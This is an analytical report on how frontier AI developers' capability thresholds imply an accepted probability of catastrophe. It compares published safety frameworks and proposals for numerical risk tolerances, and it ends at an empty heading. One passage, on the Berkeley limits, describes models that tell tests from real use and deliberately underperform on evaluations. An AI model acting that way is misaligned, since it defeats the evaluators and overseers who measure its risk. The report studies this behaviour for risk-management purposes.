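# The risk level implied by frontier AI developers' capability thresholds

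## How a capability threshold implies an accepted probability of catastrophe

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Many of them publish a safety framework, a policy on how the company will handle the risk that its models contribute to a catastrophe. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) counted twelve such frameworks, all published after a 2024 summit in Seoul where developers promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk.

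Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability, set in advance, at which the developer says extra safeguards are needed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one at the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a "High" threshold at the ability to give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices who want to create known biological or chemical threats. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called this framework the foundation of its approach.

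Neither wording contains a probability. But *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that any developer that releases powerful models accepts some chance of disaster. It gives the example of a company that accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon when it releases a system. How much risk a real developer accepts depends on where it sets the threshold, how well its safeguards work beyond that point, and how reliably its tests detect that a model has crossed it.

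### The basic terms

Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Risk thresholds are limits stated directly in those terms, and other industries use them. Koessler and colleagues cite the US aviation rule that failures that prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. For each plant, British nuclear regulators treat a member of the public's annual risk of death as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

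A risk tolerance is the most risk an organisation will accept, stated as a probability of harm of a given severity over a given period. If a developer states no tolerance, the amount of risk its rules allow is its implicit risk tolerance. Stelling and colleagues argue that such developers define acceptable risk through their choice of safeguards, which makes the choice hard for outsiders to examine.

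Capability thresholds use what a model can do as a stand-in for risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls capability an indirect proxy that is easier to measure than risk itself in its *Issue Brief* on thresholds. It also warns that capability thresholds alone may miss how people use a system after its release.

Uplift is how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with other available tools. If 2% of some group could complete the task without the model and 7% could with it, the uplift is five percentage points. A novice here means someone with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, but no specialist experience. Safeguards include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, screening prompts and answers with separate programs, watching for misuse, and protecting the model's files from theft. Residual risk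 is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place.

### Three places where a developer accepts risk

Let *r(c)* be the increase in the yearly probability of a catastrophe of at least severity *S* if a developer releases a model of capability *c* without extra safeguards, compared with not releasing it. Assume that *r* rises with *c*. Treating capability as a single number is a simplification, since a real model may be good at planning an attack but poor at solving laboratory problems. The argument does not depend on this simplification.

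Now take a developer that adds safeguards only when a model reaches a threshold *T*.

If a model's capability is below *T*, the developer releases it without extra protection and accepts the full risk *r(c)*. For a model just below *T*, that risk is nearly *r(T)*.

Above the threshold *T*, safeguards remove part of the risk. If they leave a share *k* of the risk, the developer accepts a risk of *k* × *r(c)*. If *k* stays fixed, the remaining risk grows as models become more capable. For example, if a model is ten times as dangerous as one at the threshold, safeguards that leave a tenth of its risk leave as much risk as an unprotected model at the threshold.

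Tests can also fail to detect that a model has crossed *T*. The developer then treats a dangerous model as a safe one, and accepts all of *r(c)* at a capability where *r(c)* exceeds anything the rule was meant to let through. If *m* is the probability of such a miss, the whole rule comes to this:

- for a model below *T*: accepted risk = *r(c)*
- for a model at or above *T*: accepted risk = (1 − *m*) × *k* × *r(c)* + *m* × *r(c)*

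In an invented example, a model exactly at the threshold would add a 0.1% risk of catastrophe a year. The developer first releases a model slightly below the threshold, with *r* = 0.09%, and accepts all of that risk. Its next model is well above the threshold, with *r* = 0.3%. Safeguards would cut this to 0.03%, but there is a 10% chance that the tests miss the crossing and the safeguards aren't applied. The accepted risk from this model is therefore 0.9 × 0.03% plus 0.1 × 0.3%, which is 0.027% plus 0.03%, or 0.057% a year.

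So in this example, the weaker model is the riskier release. More than half of the stronger model's accepted risk comes from the chance that the tests miss a threshold crossing. Safeguards that left a hundredth of the risk would reduce the total to about 0.033%, but even perfect safeguards could not reduce it below 0.03% without better tests.

Developers acknowledge that their tests can miss capabilities. Testers have to draw out a model's full ability with good prompts, tools and settings, a process called elicitation. OpenAI treats a one-time test result as a lower bound on what users may later get from the model. In the October 2024 entry of its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) records that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques. Tests in one domain were also not designed to establish a planned sixfold "scaling buffer", a margin for growth between rounds of testing.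 Anthropic judged the resulting risk to be minimal. By February 2026, it reported that confidently ruling out that a model had reached one of its thresholds, for automated AI research, was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

A developer can reduce this part of the risk by setting its trigger early, which is why Stelling and colleagues recommend safety margins. It can also lower *m* by applying the stricter safeguards whenever it cannot rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, though this restricts some models that never crossed it. OpenAI faced this uncertainty in 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities, the higher of its two levels.

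### Why the wording fixes no number

The 0.1% in the example is an assumption. Deriving such a figure requires facts about the world that tests of the model can't provide. According to Koessler and colleagues, these include the number, capacity and willingness of malicious actors, and how well society has prepared.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, turns the problem into six quantities for the case of a lone attacker who tries to start an epidemic:

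- the number of people with a given level of training
- the share of them who could make the virus in a laboratory
- the share whom the authorities would catch or stop
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack takes off into an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

A capability test mainly helps estimate the share who could make the virus. Righetti estimates the other quantities, with wide uncertainty, but invented numbers are enough here to show how the calculation works.

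Suppose that ten million people have the relevant basic training, and that a model at the threshold raises the share of them able to make a weapon by five percentage points, or 500,000 people. If each of these people has a one in ten million chance of trying in a given year, there will be one extra attempt every twenty years on average. If the authorities stop half of the attempts, and one in 25 of the rest reaches severity *S*, the expected rate is 0.001 catastrophes a year, which is the 0.1% assumed above.

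For the same model and threshold, the implied probability of catastrophe is 1% a year if one newly able person in a million tries, and 0.01% if one in a hundred million does.

The wording is also vague about uplift. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI's "High" biological threshold leaves unclear whether the model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. In the same invented chain, the yearly probability is one in 500,000 on the first reading and one in 50 on the second, a range too wide to infer a risk tolerance from. The problem is common. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that companies' threshold definitions remain largely qualitative, capability-based or both.

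The accepted risk also depends on how the developer releases the model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure similar to *r(c)* for misuse. For each route to harm, it multiplies the yearly number of attempts by the chance of success and by the harm per success, then subtracts the same product for a world without AI. It scales the AI-enabled harm by a factor for release conditions, which is 1 for a model that anyone can use through the company's servers, less than 1 for vetted users only, and possibly more than 1 when the company publishes the model's files, because anyone can then copy the model and remove its protections. Two developers with identically worded thresholds could therefore accept different amounts of risk.

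Anterola and colleagues estimate expected harm, whereas *r(c)* is the probability of passing a fixed severity. Converting between the two requires knowing how bad the attacks would be. A 0.1% yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people amounts to ten expected deaths a year, but if the attack would kill ten million, the same chance amounts to 10,000 expected deaths a year.

### What a stated tolerance has to specify

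A developer stating its risk tolerance would need to publish more than "0.1%". Koessler and colleagues work through what such a limit must specify, and several of the choices can greatly change its meaning.

- Severity. OpenAI counts as severe harm the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, with existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples. The same percentage would be a far stricter promise under the first definition, because it would have to cover many more events.
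- Period. A risk of 0.1% a year is about 1% over a decade. Koessler and colleagues suggest that twelve months would suit the business cycle, but note that a biological weapon may take several years to develop, so that harm from this year's model could fall outside the count.
- One model, one company or the whole industry. Suppose that five developers each release a model that would add 0.09% on its own. If each model helps different people, the total is close to 0.45%. If the same would-be attackers use whichever model is at hand, the total stays near 0.09%, and each release after the first adds almost nothing.
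- Baseline. OpenAI measures help to novices against the tools of 2021. For its threshold on novel weapons, Anthropic gives as an example a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found other developers comparing a new model with human performance, with their own previous model or with competitors' models. If the baseline moves up with every release, each step can look small while the total climbs.
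- Scope. A limit on biological attacks alone should be lower than one that covers every kind of catastrophe. US regulators of rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast, and later replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million. A developer also has to say where harm counts, and whether indirect effects of its model do.

The increase should be measured in percentage points, not as a proportion of the existing risk. Koessler and colleagues illustrate this with heart attacks and shark attacks. If deaths from both rose by 5%, the rise for heart attacks would be far worse, because they kill so many more people to begin with.

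A complete statement, again with invented figures, might be that releasing this model with its safeguards adds no more than 0.01 percentage points to the yearly probability of a biological attack that kills at least 10,000 people anywhere in the world, compared with a world that has only the AI models of 2023.

### A ceiling, and nobody's stated preference

If an outside analyst estimates *r(T)* for a developer's threshold at 0.1% a year, that estimate does not show that the developer considers a 0.1% risk acceptable.

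The value *r(T)* is only an upper bound on the risk from models that really are below the threshold, and the true figure may be much lower. Attacks usually require several steps that must all succeed, so Anterola and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the steps together in their model of cyberattacks. If four steps of a five-step attack each succeed 90% of the time and the fifth succeeds 1% of the time, the whole attack works in about 0.7% of attempts. A model that raises the hard step to 50% brings the total to about 33%, a fiftyfold increase from one new ability. If a developer sets its threshold at exactly that ability, models just below it carry only a small fraction of *r(T)*. Some of these models may also have partial safeguards, since OpenAI says it will start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding.

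The bound applies to each correctly classified model separately. The combined risk from several models below the threshold can exceed *r(T)*, and so can the risk from a single model that crossed the threshold without being detected by the tests.

There is also little reason to think that developers chose their thresholds with a probability in mind. Anterola and colleagues describe the thresholds as ad hoc, with limited justification. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and paid less attention to how likely that was. They add that this can make thresholds too strict, because other obstacles may prevent a capability from leading to disaster. The probability implied by a threshold could therefore just as easily be lower as higher than the one the developer would accept if asked.

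A developer that sees a credible estimate of *r(T)* and keeps its threshold comes closer to endorsing that figure. Koessler and colleagues allow that keeping the threshold could still be defensible, because the capability may bring substantial benefits or the developer may have good grounds to distrust the estimate.

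## What the Seoul commitments and company frameworks say and leave out

Outsiders would have less need to estimate *r(T)* if developers published their own limits on risk. On 21 May 2024, at the Seoul summit, sixteen AI companies agreed to a short voluntary text that could have produced such limits, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). More companies had joined by February 2025. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and most of the existing frameworks stem from that promise. When Stelling and colleagues checked, six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had still not published one.

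### What the signatories promised

According to the UK government's press release, each framework would describe when severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be 'deemed intolerable'". The phrase does not specify who decides this, but the natural reading is that the company does. The law firm Freshfields reads it this way in its summary for clients, writing that risks "would be deemed by it to be 'intolerable'". Companies also agreed to take input from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate", but no outside body has to approve a threshold.

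A footnote to the commitments lists what a company may use to define its thresholds: the model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the context of deployment, or other relevant risk factors. Only estimates of risk would directly give a probability. Since a company may choose any of these, a framework without an estimate of risk is still consistent with the commitments.

The signatories also agreed to explain how they decided on their thresholds and to give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk. A good explanation could have provided much of the information that a stated risk tolerance would. To explain why the threshold is set at helping people with an undergraduate degree rather than people with a doctorate, a developer would have to discuss how many people would gain a dangerous ability and how many of them might use it. But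 the commitments don't specify how detailed the explanation must be, so a sentence about consulting experts might be enough.

Each company therefore decides for itself how bad a "severe" risk is, over what period and against what baseline to measure it, how much mitigation is adequate, and what probability is intolerable. A company could keep the promise by refusing to release any model that added more than 1% to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. It could also keep the promise with a limit of 0.0001%, or without choosing a figure.

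The companies' most demanding pledge is to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards can make it safe enough to meet the thresholds. This pledge is clear if the threshold is a level of risk, but harder to apply to a capability threshold, because filtering a model's answers reduces the danger to the public without changing the model's underlying ability.

One reading of the pledge is that a model above the threshold, with its safeguards, should be no more dangerous than an unprotected model exactly at the threshold. In the earlier notation, *k* × *r(c)* must not exceed *r(T)*. If a model without safeguards is three times as dangerous as one at the threshold, its safeguards must remove at least two-thirds of the risk. If it is a hundred times as dangerous, they must remove at least 99%. On this reading, *r(T)* limits the risk from every model the company releases, including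 those above the threshold.

Companies have generally set a separate standard for safeguards instead. OpenAI's standard is that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The risk that OpenAI accepts from its most capable models therefore depends on what "sufficiently" means, and readers can't work it out from the threshold alone.

### The frameworks compared

The current version of Anthropic's policy, 3.4, took effect in July 2026. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI is doing so because most of the document dates from December 2023 and OpenAI thinks it no longer fits the systems it is building. OpenAI still used the old framework to classify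 a new model in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026.

OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The table covers both OpenAI documents. For Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, it gives the 2025 wording that Stelling and colleagues quote or describe, which the companies may have revised since.

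| Framework | Wording relevant to biological weapons | Severity | Probability | Reasons for the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026, known weapons | Model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain weapons and deploy them | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | None | No derivation |
| Anthropic, July 2026, novel weapons | Model can replace scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | None | Scarce expertise is the main barrier today |
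| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known threats | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | None | Criteria for which risks to track |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Same wording, as the second of three tiers | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident | OpenAI says it estimates probability, but gives no limit | Examples of the help expected at each tier |
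| Google DeepMind, 2025 | "Critical Capability Levels" that bring "heightened risk of severe harm" | "Severe", without a definition | None | Refers to research and industry forums |
| Meta, 2025 | Model would "uniquely enable" a listed threat scenario | Catastrophic outcomes, described in words | None, but Meta hopes for better quantification | Scenarios that lead to each outcome |
| xAI, August 2025 | Five steps by which AI could help make a biological or chemical weapon | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage | None | A published account of those steps |

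In 2025, two other companies came a little closer to stating a probability. Cohere, which builds models for businesses, rated the likelihood and severity of various harms on a scale from low to very high. The chipmaker NVIDIA defined risk as likelihood multiplied by severity and by "observability". Neither method produces a limit an outsider could check. Cohere did not apply its ratings to particular routes to harm, and NVIDIA's formula did not seem connected to any risk scenario, according to Stelling and colleagues. One reader could also take a "low" likelihood to mean one in twenty, while another could take it to mean one in a million.

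The severity column has the most numbers, and they vary widely. COVID-19 killed about seven million people by official counts, some 140,000 times the 50 deaths in OpenAI's legal framework. OpenAI's two documents differ by a factor of at least 20 in casualties and at least 100 in money. The company says the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently because it serves a different purpose.

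These gaps would matter a great deal if companies began to publish probabilities. Suppose, in an invented example, that attacks become five times rarer with each tenfold increase in deaths. If the yearly chance of an attack that kills at least 50 people is 0.1%, then the chance of one that kills at least 5,000 is 0.004%, and the chance of one that kills at least five million is about one in three million. Three equally safe companies could each truthfully publish a different one of these figures, and the company with the lowest figure would look thousands of times safer than the company with the highest.

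xAI's figure of 100 deaths identifies the kind of event that it wants to prevent, but sets no limit on how likely such an event may be.

### What "significant" and "meaningful" leave open

A model could cross one of Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds for known weapons and not the other, although the two look almost the same. Anthropic's covers making or obtaining a weapon and also deploying it, while OpenAI's covers only making it. A model that could help a novice grow a pathogen but not spread it would meet OpenAI's wording but might not meet Anthropic's.

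OpenAI's threshold, however, requires the help to achieve more. The model's assistance has to *enable* novices to create the threat, which suggests that some of them succeed. Anthropic's threshold only requires the model to *significantly help*. A model that raised a novice's chance of success from almost zero to something still low might count under Anthropic's wording but not under OpenAI's.

"Significantly" has at least three plausible meanings here. It could mean that the effect is statistically significant, which even a tiny effect can be in a large enough trial. It could mean that the novice's chance of success rises by some large factor, such as two. It could also refer to the number of people who become able to build a weapon.

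Suppose that one novice in a thousand could complete the task without the model, and that the model doubles this to two in a thousand. In the earlier hypothetical example, where ten million people have basic training, 10,000 more people could then complete the task, which adds about 0.002% to the yearly probability of catastrophe. If the model instead raises the figure to fifty in a thousand, it adds close to 0.1%. Both models could be said to "significantly help" novices, but the second adds about fifty times as much risk as the first.

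A model might also save time without changing who succeeds in the end. If it cuts a project from four years to one, the authorities have less time to notice it, and an attacker is less likely to give up. Neither company's wording makes clear whether saving time in this way counts.

OpenAI's legal framework narrows the meaning of "meaningful" by describing the tiers on either side of the threshold. In the lowest tier, a model gives novices little advantage over search engines, or gives "minor uplift" to experts. Examples in this tier include step-by-step guidance with specific parameters and help with common failures. In the second tier, the model's information resembles direct contact with a specialist, would be hard for a layperson to find elsewhere, and lets the user solve problems.

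These examples are useful for designing a test, which could compare a group that has the model with a group that has a human adviser. They are less useful for working out how much risk OpenAI accepts, because it does not say how many users must reach this standard or how often the advice must work. They also show that a model can give fairly detailed instructions and still be in the lowest tier.

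Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons describes the people involved more specifically than any other in the table. It concerns a team that might have millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading programmes. The model would replace one of a small number (Anthropic's example is "hundreds") of world-leading specialists. An analyst could try to count the teams that have the money and the intent but lack the specialist. To estimate a probability, the analyst would also need the chance that such a team tries and the chance that it succeeds with the model.

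The standards for safeguards are at least as vague. Anthropic's 2025 policy, as quoted by Stelling and colleagues, required that realistic attackers be "highly unlikely" to "consistently" extract information that "greatly" increases their ability to cause a catastrophe. If two readers' interpretations of each of these three terms differ by a factor of ten, their estimates of the remaining risk could differ by a factor of a thousand. OpenAI writes of "acceptable levels", and Meta wrote of "moderate" ones. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if the risks are "material and unjustifiable", which neither defines the limit nor commits xAI to act when it is reached.

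Anthropic's current wording comes closest to a limit on probability. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using or stealing a model. This concerns an increase in probability, which is the right kind of quantity, but it lacks a number. If the chance of such a catastrophe is 0.02% a year without the model, reading "significantly" as a doubling would let the model add nearly 0.02 percentage points, while reading it as an increase of a tenth would allow only 0.002.

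Companies can define thresholds more precisely. For automated AI research, Anthropic specifies a doubling in the rate of progress, and OpenAI specifies a generational improvement in a fifth of the usual time. These figures make it easier to judge whether a model has reached the threshold, but they measure capability, so the level of risk the companies accept remains unknown.

### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

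The most systematic check of what the frameworks contain is a study that Stelling and her co-authors carried out at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. The study, which first appeared in December 2025, scores the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria, from 0% for no mention of a practice to 100% for an exemplary treatment. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers assigned the initial scores and two others reviewed them. The study gives supporting quotations and reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so readers can see where they disagree.

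Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Meta scored 22% on setting a risk tolerance, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%.

Meta's lead comes from its descriptions of outcomes. It earned 75% for naming, in words, the catastrophes it wants to prevent in each area of risk. It earned 10% for stating severity together with probability, and only because it said it hoped research would improve the "quantification of risks and benefits". OpenAI also earned 10% on this criterion, for defining severe harm in numbers, but Stelling and colleagues could not tell what probability of such harm the company would accept. They found no company that stated severity and probability together.

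The scoring also covered the kind of explanation that the Seoul signatories had promised. No company documented a process for setting its risk tolerance. Almost all scores were zero for seeking outside guidance on the tolerance and for justifying departures from industry norms. Google DeepMind received 10% for its references to research and industry forums.

The frameworks had the same gap for safeguards. No company scored above 10% for setting measurable targets, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions). No company showed in advance that its safeguards would bring the remaining risk below a stated limit, either. Without a figure for how well the safeguards must work, an outsider cannot estimate *k*, the share of the risk that remains after they are applied.

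To see how much a company could improve by copying its rivals, Stelling and colleagues combined the best score any company had achieved on each criterion. The combined score was 75% for governance, which covers matters such as audits and who makes decisions, but only 39% for the part of the study that includes risk tolerance, the lowest of the four parts. A company could improve its audits by copying competitors, but none of them has a numerical risk tolerance to copy.

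The study's limits affect its overall scores more than they affect this finding. It scores companies' documents rather than their practice, so a company with careful internal methods but a thin public framework would score badly, while one that broke its promises could score well. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results.

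The scores also reflect whether a practice is present, not how good it is. A developer could score highly for defining a threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model. Scoring also involves some unavoidable judgement. Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind, whereas another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute this difference to their focus on the text of the frameworks, since other raters also count safety research and model cards.

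SaferAI is not neutral either. Stelling and colleagues disclose that it helped G42, an Abu Dhabi company, write its framework, which came third. They took their criteria from an earlier proposal for AI risk management led by Siméon Campos, a co-author of the study. That proposal calls for a risk tolerance stated as probability and severity, so any company that prefers capability thresholds will lose marks by design. The low scores show that the frameworks lack such a figure, but they don't establish that frameworks should include one.

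Checking whether a framework contains a probability is mostly a matter of reading it, so these limits give little reason to doubt the answer. The most important limit is scope, since a probability that a company published in a model card or kept in an internal file would not have counted.

### What has changed since the study

Stelling and colleagues scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, in which Anthropic promised measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy had tied safeguards to an acceptable level of risk since its first version. The February 2026 rewrite turned the strictest standards into industry-wide recommendations that Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. The study's description of Anthropic's risk tolerance is therefore out of date, but the rewrite did not replace "acceptable" with a number.

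The rewrite added a new place where a number could appear. Anthropic is to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the risk left after safeguards for each type of threat, the overall level of risk, and whether the benefits justify it. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic says these reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models". But the policy's list of required contents does not specify that the risk assessment be numerical, so a report could meet every item on the list and describe the risk only as "low".

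OpenAI's change is more relevant to the study's main finding. In its May 2026 framework, OpenAI writes that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from biological and chemical weapons, and considers both when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. It says it does not deploy a model whose risk exceeds "acceptable levels", and that it documents why it considers the risk acceptable and what conditions might change that judgement. These are most of the parts of a risk tolerance, but the section on accepting risk gives no figure for the acceptable level.

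OpenAI may not have such a figure even internally. It writes that it estimates these risks "where appropriate and practicable using risk tiers", and the tiers describe what a model can do. The public text leaves unclear whether the estimate is just the tier, which would make it a capability threshold under another name, or a separate calculation, whose result would be the answer that Stelling and colleagues could not find.

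OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" severe risks. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the framework did not yet specify how OpenAI would respond if a model reached the higher, "Critical" thresholds. In September 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, the first of its models to do so, and therefore had to set out safeguards for it.

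Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* announced work on a framework for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments about a system's risk. OpenAI takes the term from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and describes their level of rigour as something to build towards. Regulators in those industries have published numerical limits for judging safety arguments. Without such a limit, a reader of an AI safety case could check its evidence and reasoning, but would have no agreed standard for deciding whether the remaining risk is small enough.

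## The case for stating a risk tolerance first and deriving thresholds from it

Some researchers want developers to decide how much risk is too much before they write capability thresholds. Every release of a powerful model already accepts some risk, so developers are applying a limit even if they don't state it, and stating it would let outsiders examine it. Koessler and colleagues add that companies already make the underlying judgements implicitly, such as how much to value a human life and how cautious to be under uncertainty.

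### Deriving a threshold from a limit

Koessler and colleagues propose that a company first set a risk threshold. The company then builds a risk model, which traces the paths from an AI system's capabilities to harm, and uses it to find the capability at which the risk would exceed the risk threshold without extra safeguards. That capability becomes the capability threshold. The risk model also helps identify safeguards that would reduce the risk to below the risk threshold.

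Deriving a threshold from a risk tolerance reverses the earlier hypothetical calculation, in which a model that enabled 500,000 more people to make a weapon added 0.1% to the yearly probability of catastrophe. If the company instead starts with a limit of 0.01%, then under the same assumptions about attackers and the authorities, the model may enable at most 50,000 more people. That is 0.5% of the ten million people with basic training, so the capability threshold should be 0.5 percentage points of uplift instead of five.

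A strict limit can produce a threshold that is very hard to test. By the usual statistical standards, a trial needs about 270 people in each group to distinguish a 7% success rate from a 2% one, and about 14,000 in each group to distinguish 2.5% from 2%. The company would probably have to rely on a signal that is easier to measure, such as the model's score on a set of test questions, and set its trigger early to allow for error.

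Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that a complete risk model is extremely difficult to build. They suggest starting with a few key scenarios and drawing on near misses, small-scale harms and trends. They also recommend sensitivity analysis, which means changing one assumption at a time to see how much the result changes. In the example, a tenfold error in the share of people willing to attack would change the permitted uplift tenfold.

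Because risk estimates are still unreliable, Koessler and colleagues want the limit to inform decisions without dictating them. Companies would mainly act on their capability thresholds, which they would set using the risk limit, expert judgement and safe design principles such as redundancy. They could also estimate a particular model's risk before release and compare it with the limit, in case a capability threshold was wrong or out of date. A result above the limit might require the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests with outside evaluators, but it would not automatically block the release.

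This freedom to overrule a limit weakens two of their own arguments for risk limits, which are that limits make companies act on their estimates and stop them from deciding afterwards that a risk is acceptable. Requiring the board to record each exception and its reasons would preserve some of the benefit.

### Linking the limit to safeguards

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter scheme, in which a developer must halt development if it can't keep risk within its tolerance. Stelling and colleagues based their scoring criteria on this proposal.

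The first of the scheme's three parts is a risk tolerance, ideally with numbers for both probability and severity. Where severity is hard to quantify, a developer can describe the harm in words and put a number only on its probability. Campos and colleagues give the example of a 10% annual limit on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

The second part is a key risk indicator, a measurable sign of danger such as a test score. To interpret a score in terms of risk, a developer could survey experts over several rounds. The developer might ask them which cybersecurity task a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company by ten percentage points.

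The third part is a key control indicator, which measures how well safeguards work. It could be the rate at which users get past a model's restrictions, or a security level that describes how hard the model is to steal.

Any two of these determine the third. In the earlier notation, *k* × *r(c)* must not exceed the tolerance, where *r(c)* is the risk without safeguards and *k* is the share that safeguards leave. With an invented tolerance of 0.02% a year, the rule might look like this:

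| Score on a test of dangerous skills | Yearly risk without safeguards | Largest share of the risk that safeguards may leave |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.02% | All of it |
| 45% | 0.1% | One-fifth |
| 60% | 0.4% | One-twentieth |

Here the tolerance and the score determine how good the safeguards must be. If the best available safeguards leave a tenth of the risk, the tolerance and the safeguards instead determine the highest permissible score. That score is somewhere between 45% and 60%, where the risk without safeguards reaches 0.2%. Campos and colleagues expect that developers will often be limited by the available safeguards, because few exist for the gravest risks and capability is the main thing a developer can adjust.

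If a company releases a model that scores 60%, with safeguards that cut the risk from 0.4% to 0.04% a year, it accepts the remaining 0.04% even if it has never chosen that figure. An outside analyst could work out a developer's implicit risk tolerance this way, given good estimates of the risk without safeguards and of how well the safeguards work.

The calculation assumes that tests always detect a dangerous model. If they have a 10% chance of missing the model that scores 60%, that adds a yearly risk of 0.04%, twice the tolerance. Campos and colleagues therefore want developers to use tests that put an upper bound on a model's ability, and to repeat them during training and after release. They also acknowledge that linking test scores to real-world risk is still hard with current methods. Their example, which pairs a 60% score on a cybersecurity benchmark with a particular security level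 and a 1% yearly risk, is fictional.

They compare the tolerance to a budget that a developer can divide among capabilities. A company that specialises in coding might allot more of its budget to cyber risk and less to biological risk. To do this, it would have to add up very different risks. Ziosi and colleagues found that existing frameworks mostly assess each risk separately and often give no method for combining them.

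### The limits proposed at Berkeley

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, propose limits that a developer could use now. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, they consider a model an intolerable risk if, at any relevant stage of an attack, it does one of the following:

- raises an attacker's chance of success, given an attempt, by at least 25 percentage points
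- raises the accuracy, completeness or a similar quality of an attack plan by at least 25 points on a 100-point scale
- closes half the gap between non-experts and experts, provided that this is a gain of at least 10 points

They also suggest a limit for models that might deceive their evaluators. A model crosses this limit if it can tell whether it is being tested or in real use at least 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They reason that such a model could deliberately underperform on tests. They have less confidence in this limit, partly because a deceptive model could also answer these questions at random.

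Most of their other limits are qualitative. For cyberattacks, one criterion is whether the model has enough "expertise and ingenuity" to help create novel or highly sophisticated attacks.

Raman and colleagues justify their numbers mainly by the need for a margin of safety. They aim for a "substantial" effect, between a detectable effect and a "severe" one. A limit at the first detectable effect would discourage developers from running sensitive tests, while one at the severe level, where a non-expert performs like an expert, would leave no room for error. They also argue that some limits should be set without counting on a model's safeguards, since users can often get around them or remove them by further training. Because evidence is limited, they prefer "good, not perfect" limits now to better ones later.

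This is a reasonable argument for caution, but it doesn't justify choosing 25 points over 10 or 40. Raman and colleagues note that 25 points is roughly equivalent to a "Yellow Line" that Anthropic had used in its testing. They did not derive the figure from a stated probability of catastrophe, and they write that explicit risk tolerances and estimates of likelihood should ideally supplement their limits.

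Without a risk model, the same 25-point increase can represent very different amounts of danger. In the earlier five-stage attack, four stages succeed 90% of the time and one only 1% of the time. A model that raises the hard stage from 1% to 26% increases the success rate of the whole attack by about 16 percentage points. Suppose instead that one of the easier stages starts at 70% and a model raises it to 95%, while the hard stage stays at 1%. The success rate of the whole attack then rises by only about 0.2 points. Both models cross the limit, but the first adds about ninety times as much to the attacker's chance of success. The Berkeley limits are therefore best read as precise capability thresholds. Adopting them would clarify when a developer will act, but not how much risk it accepts.

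### What a stated tolerance would change

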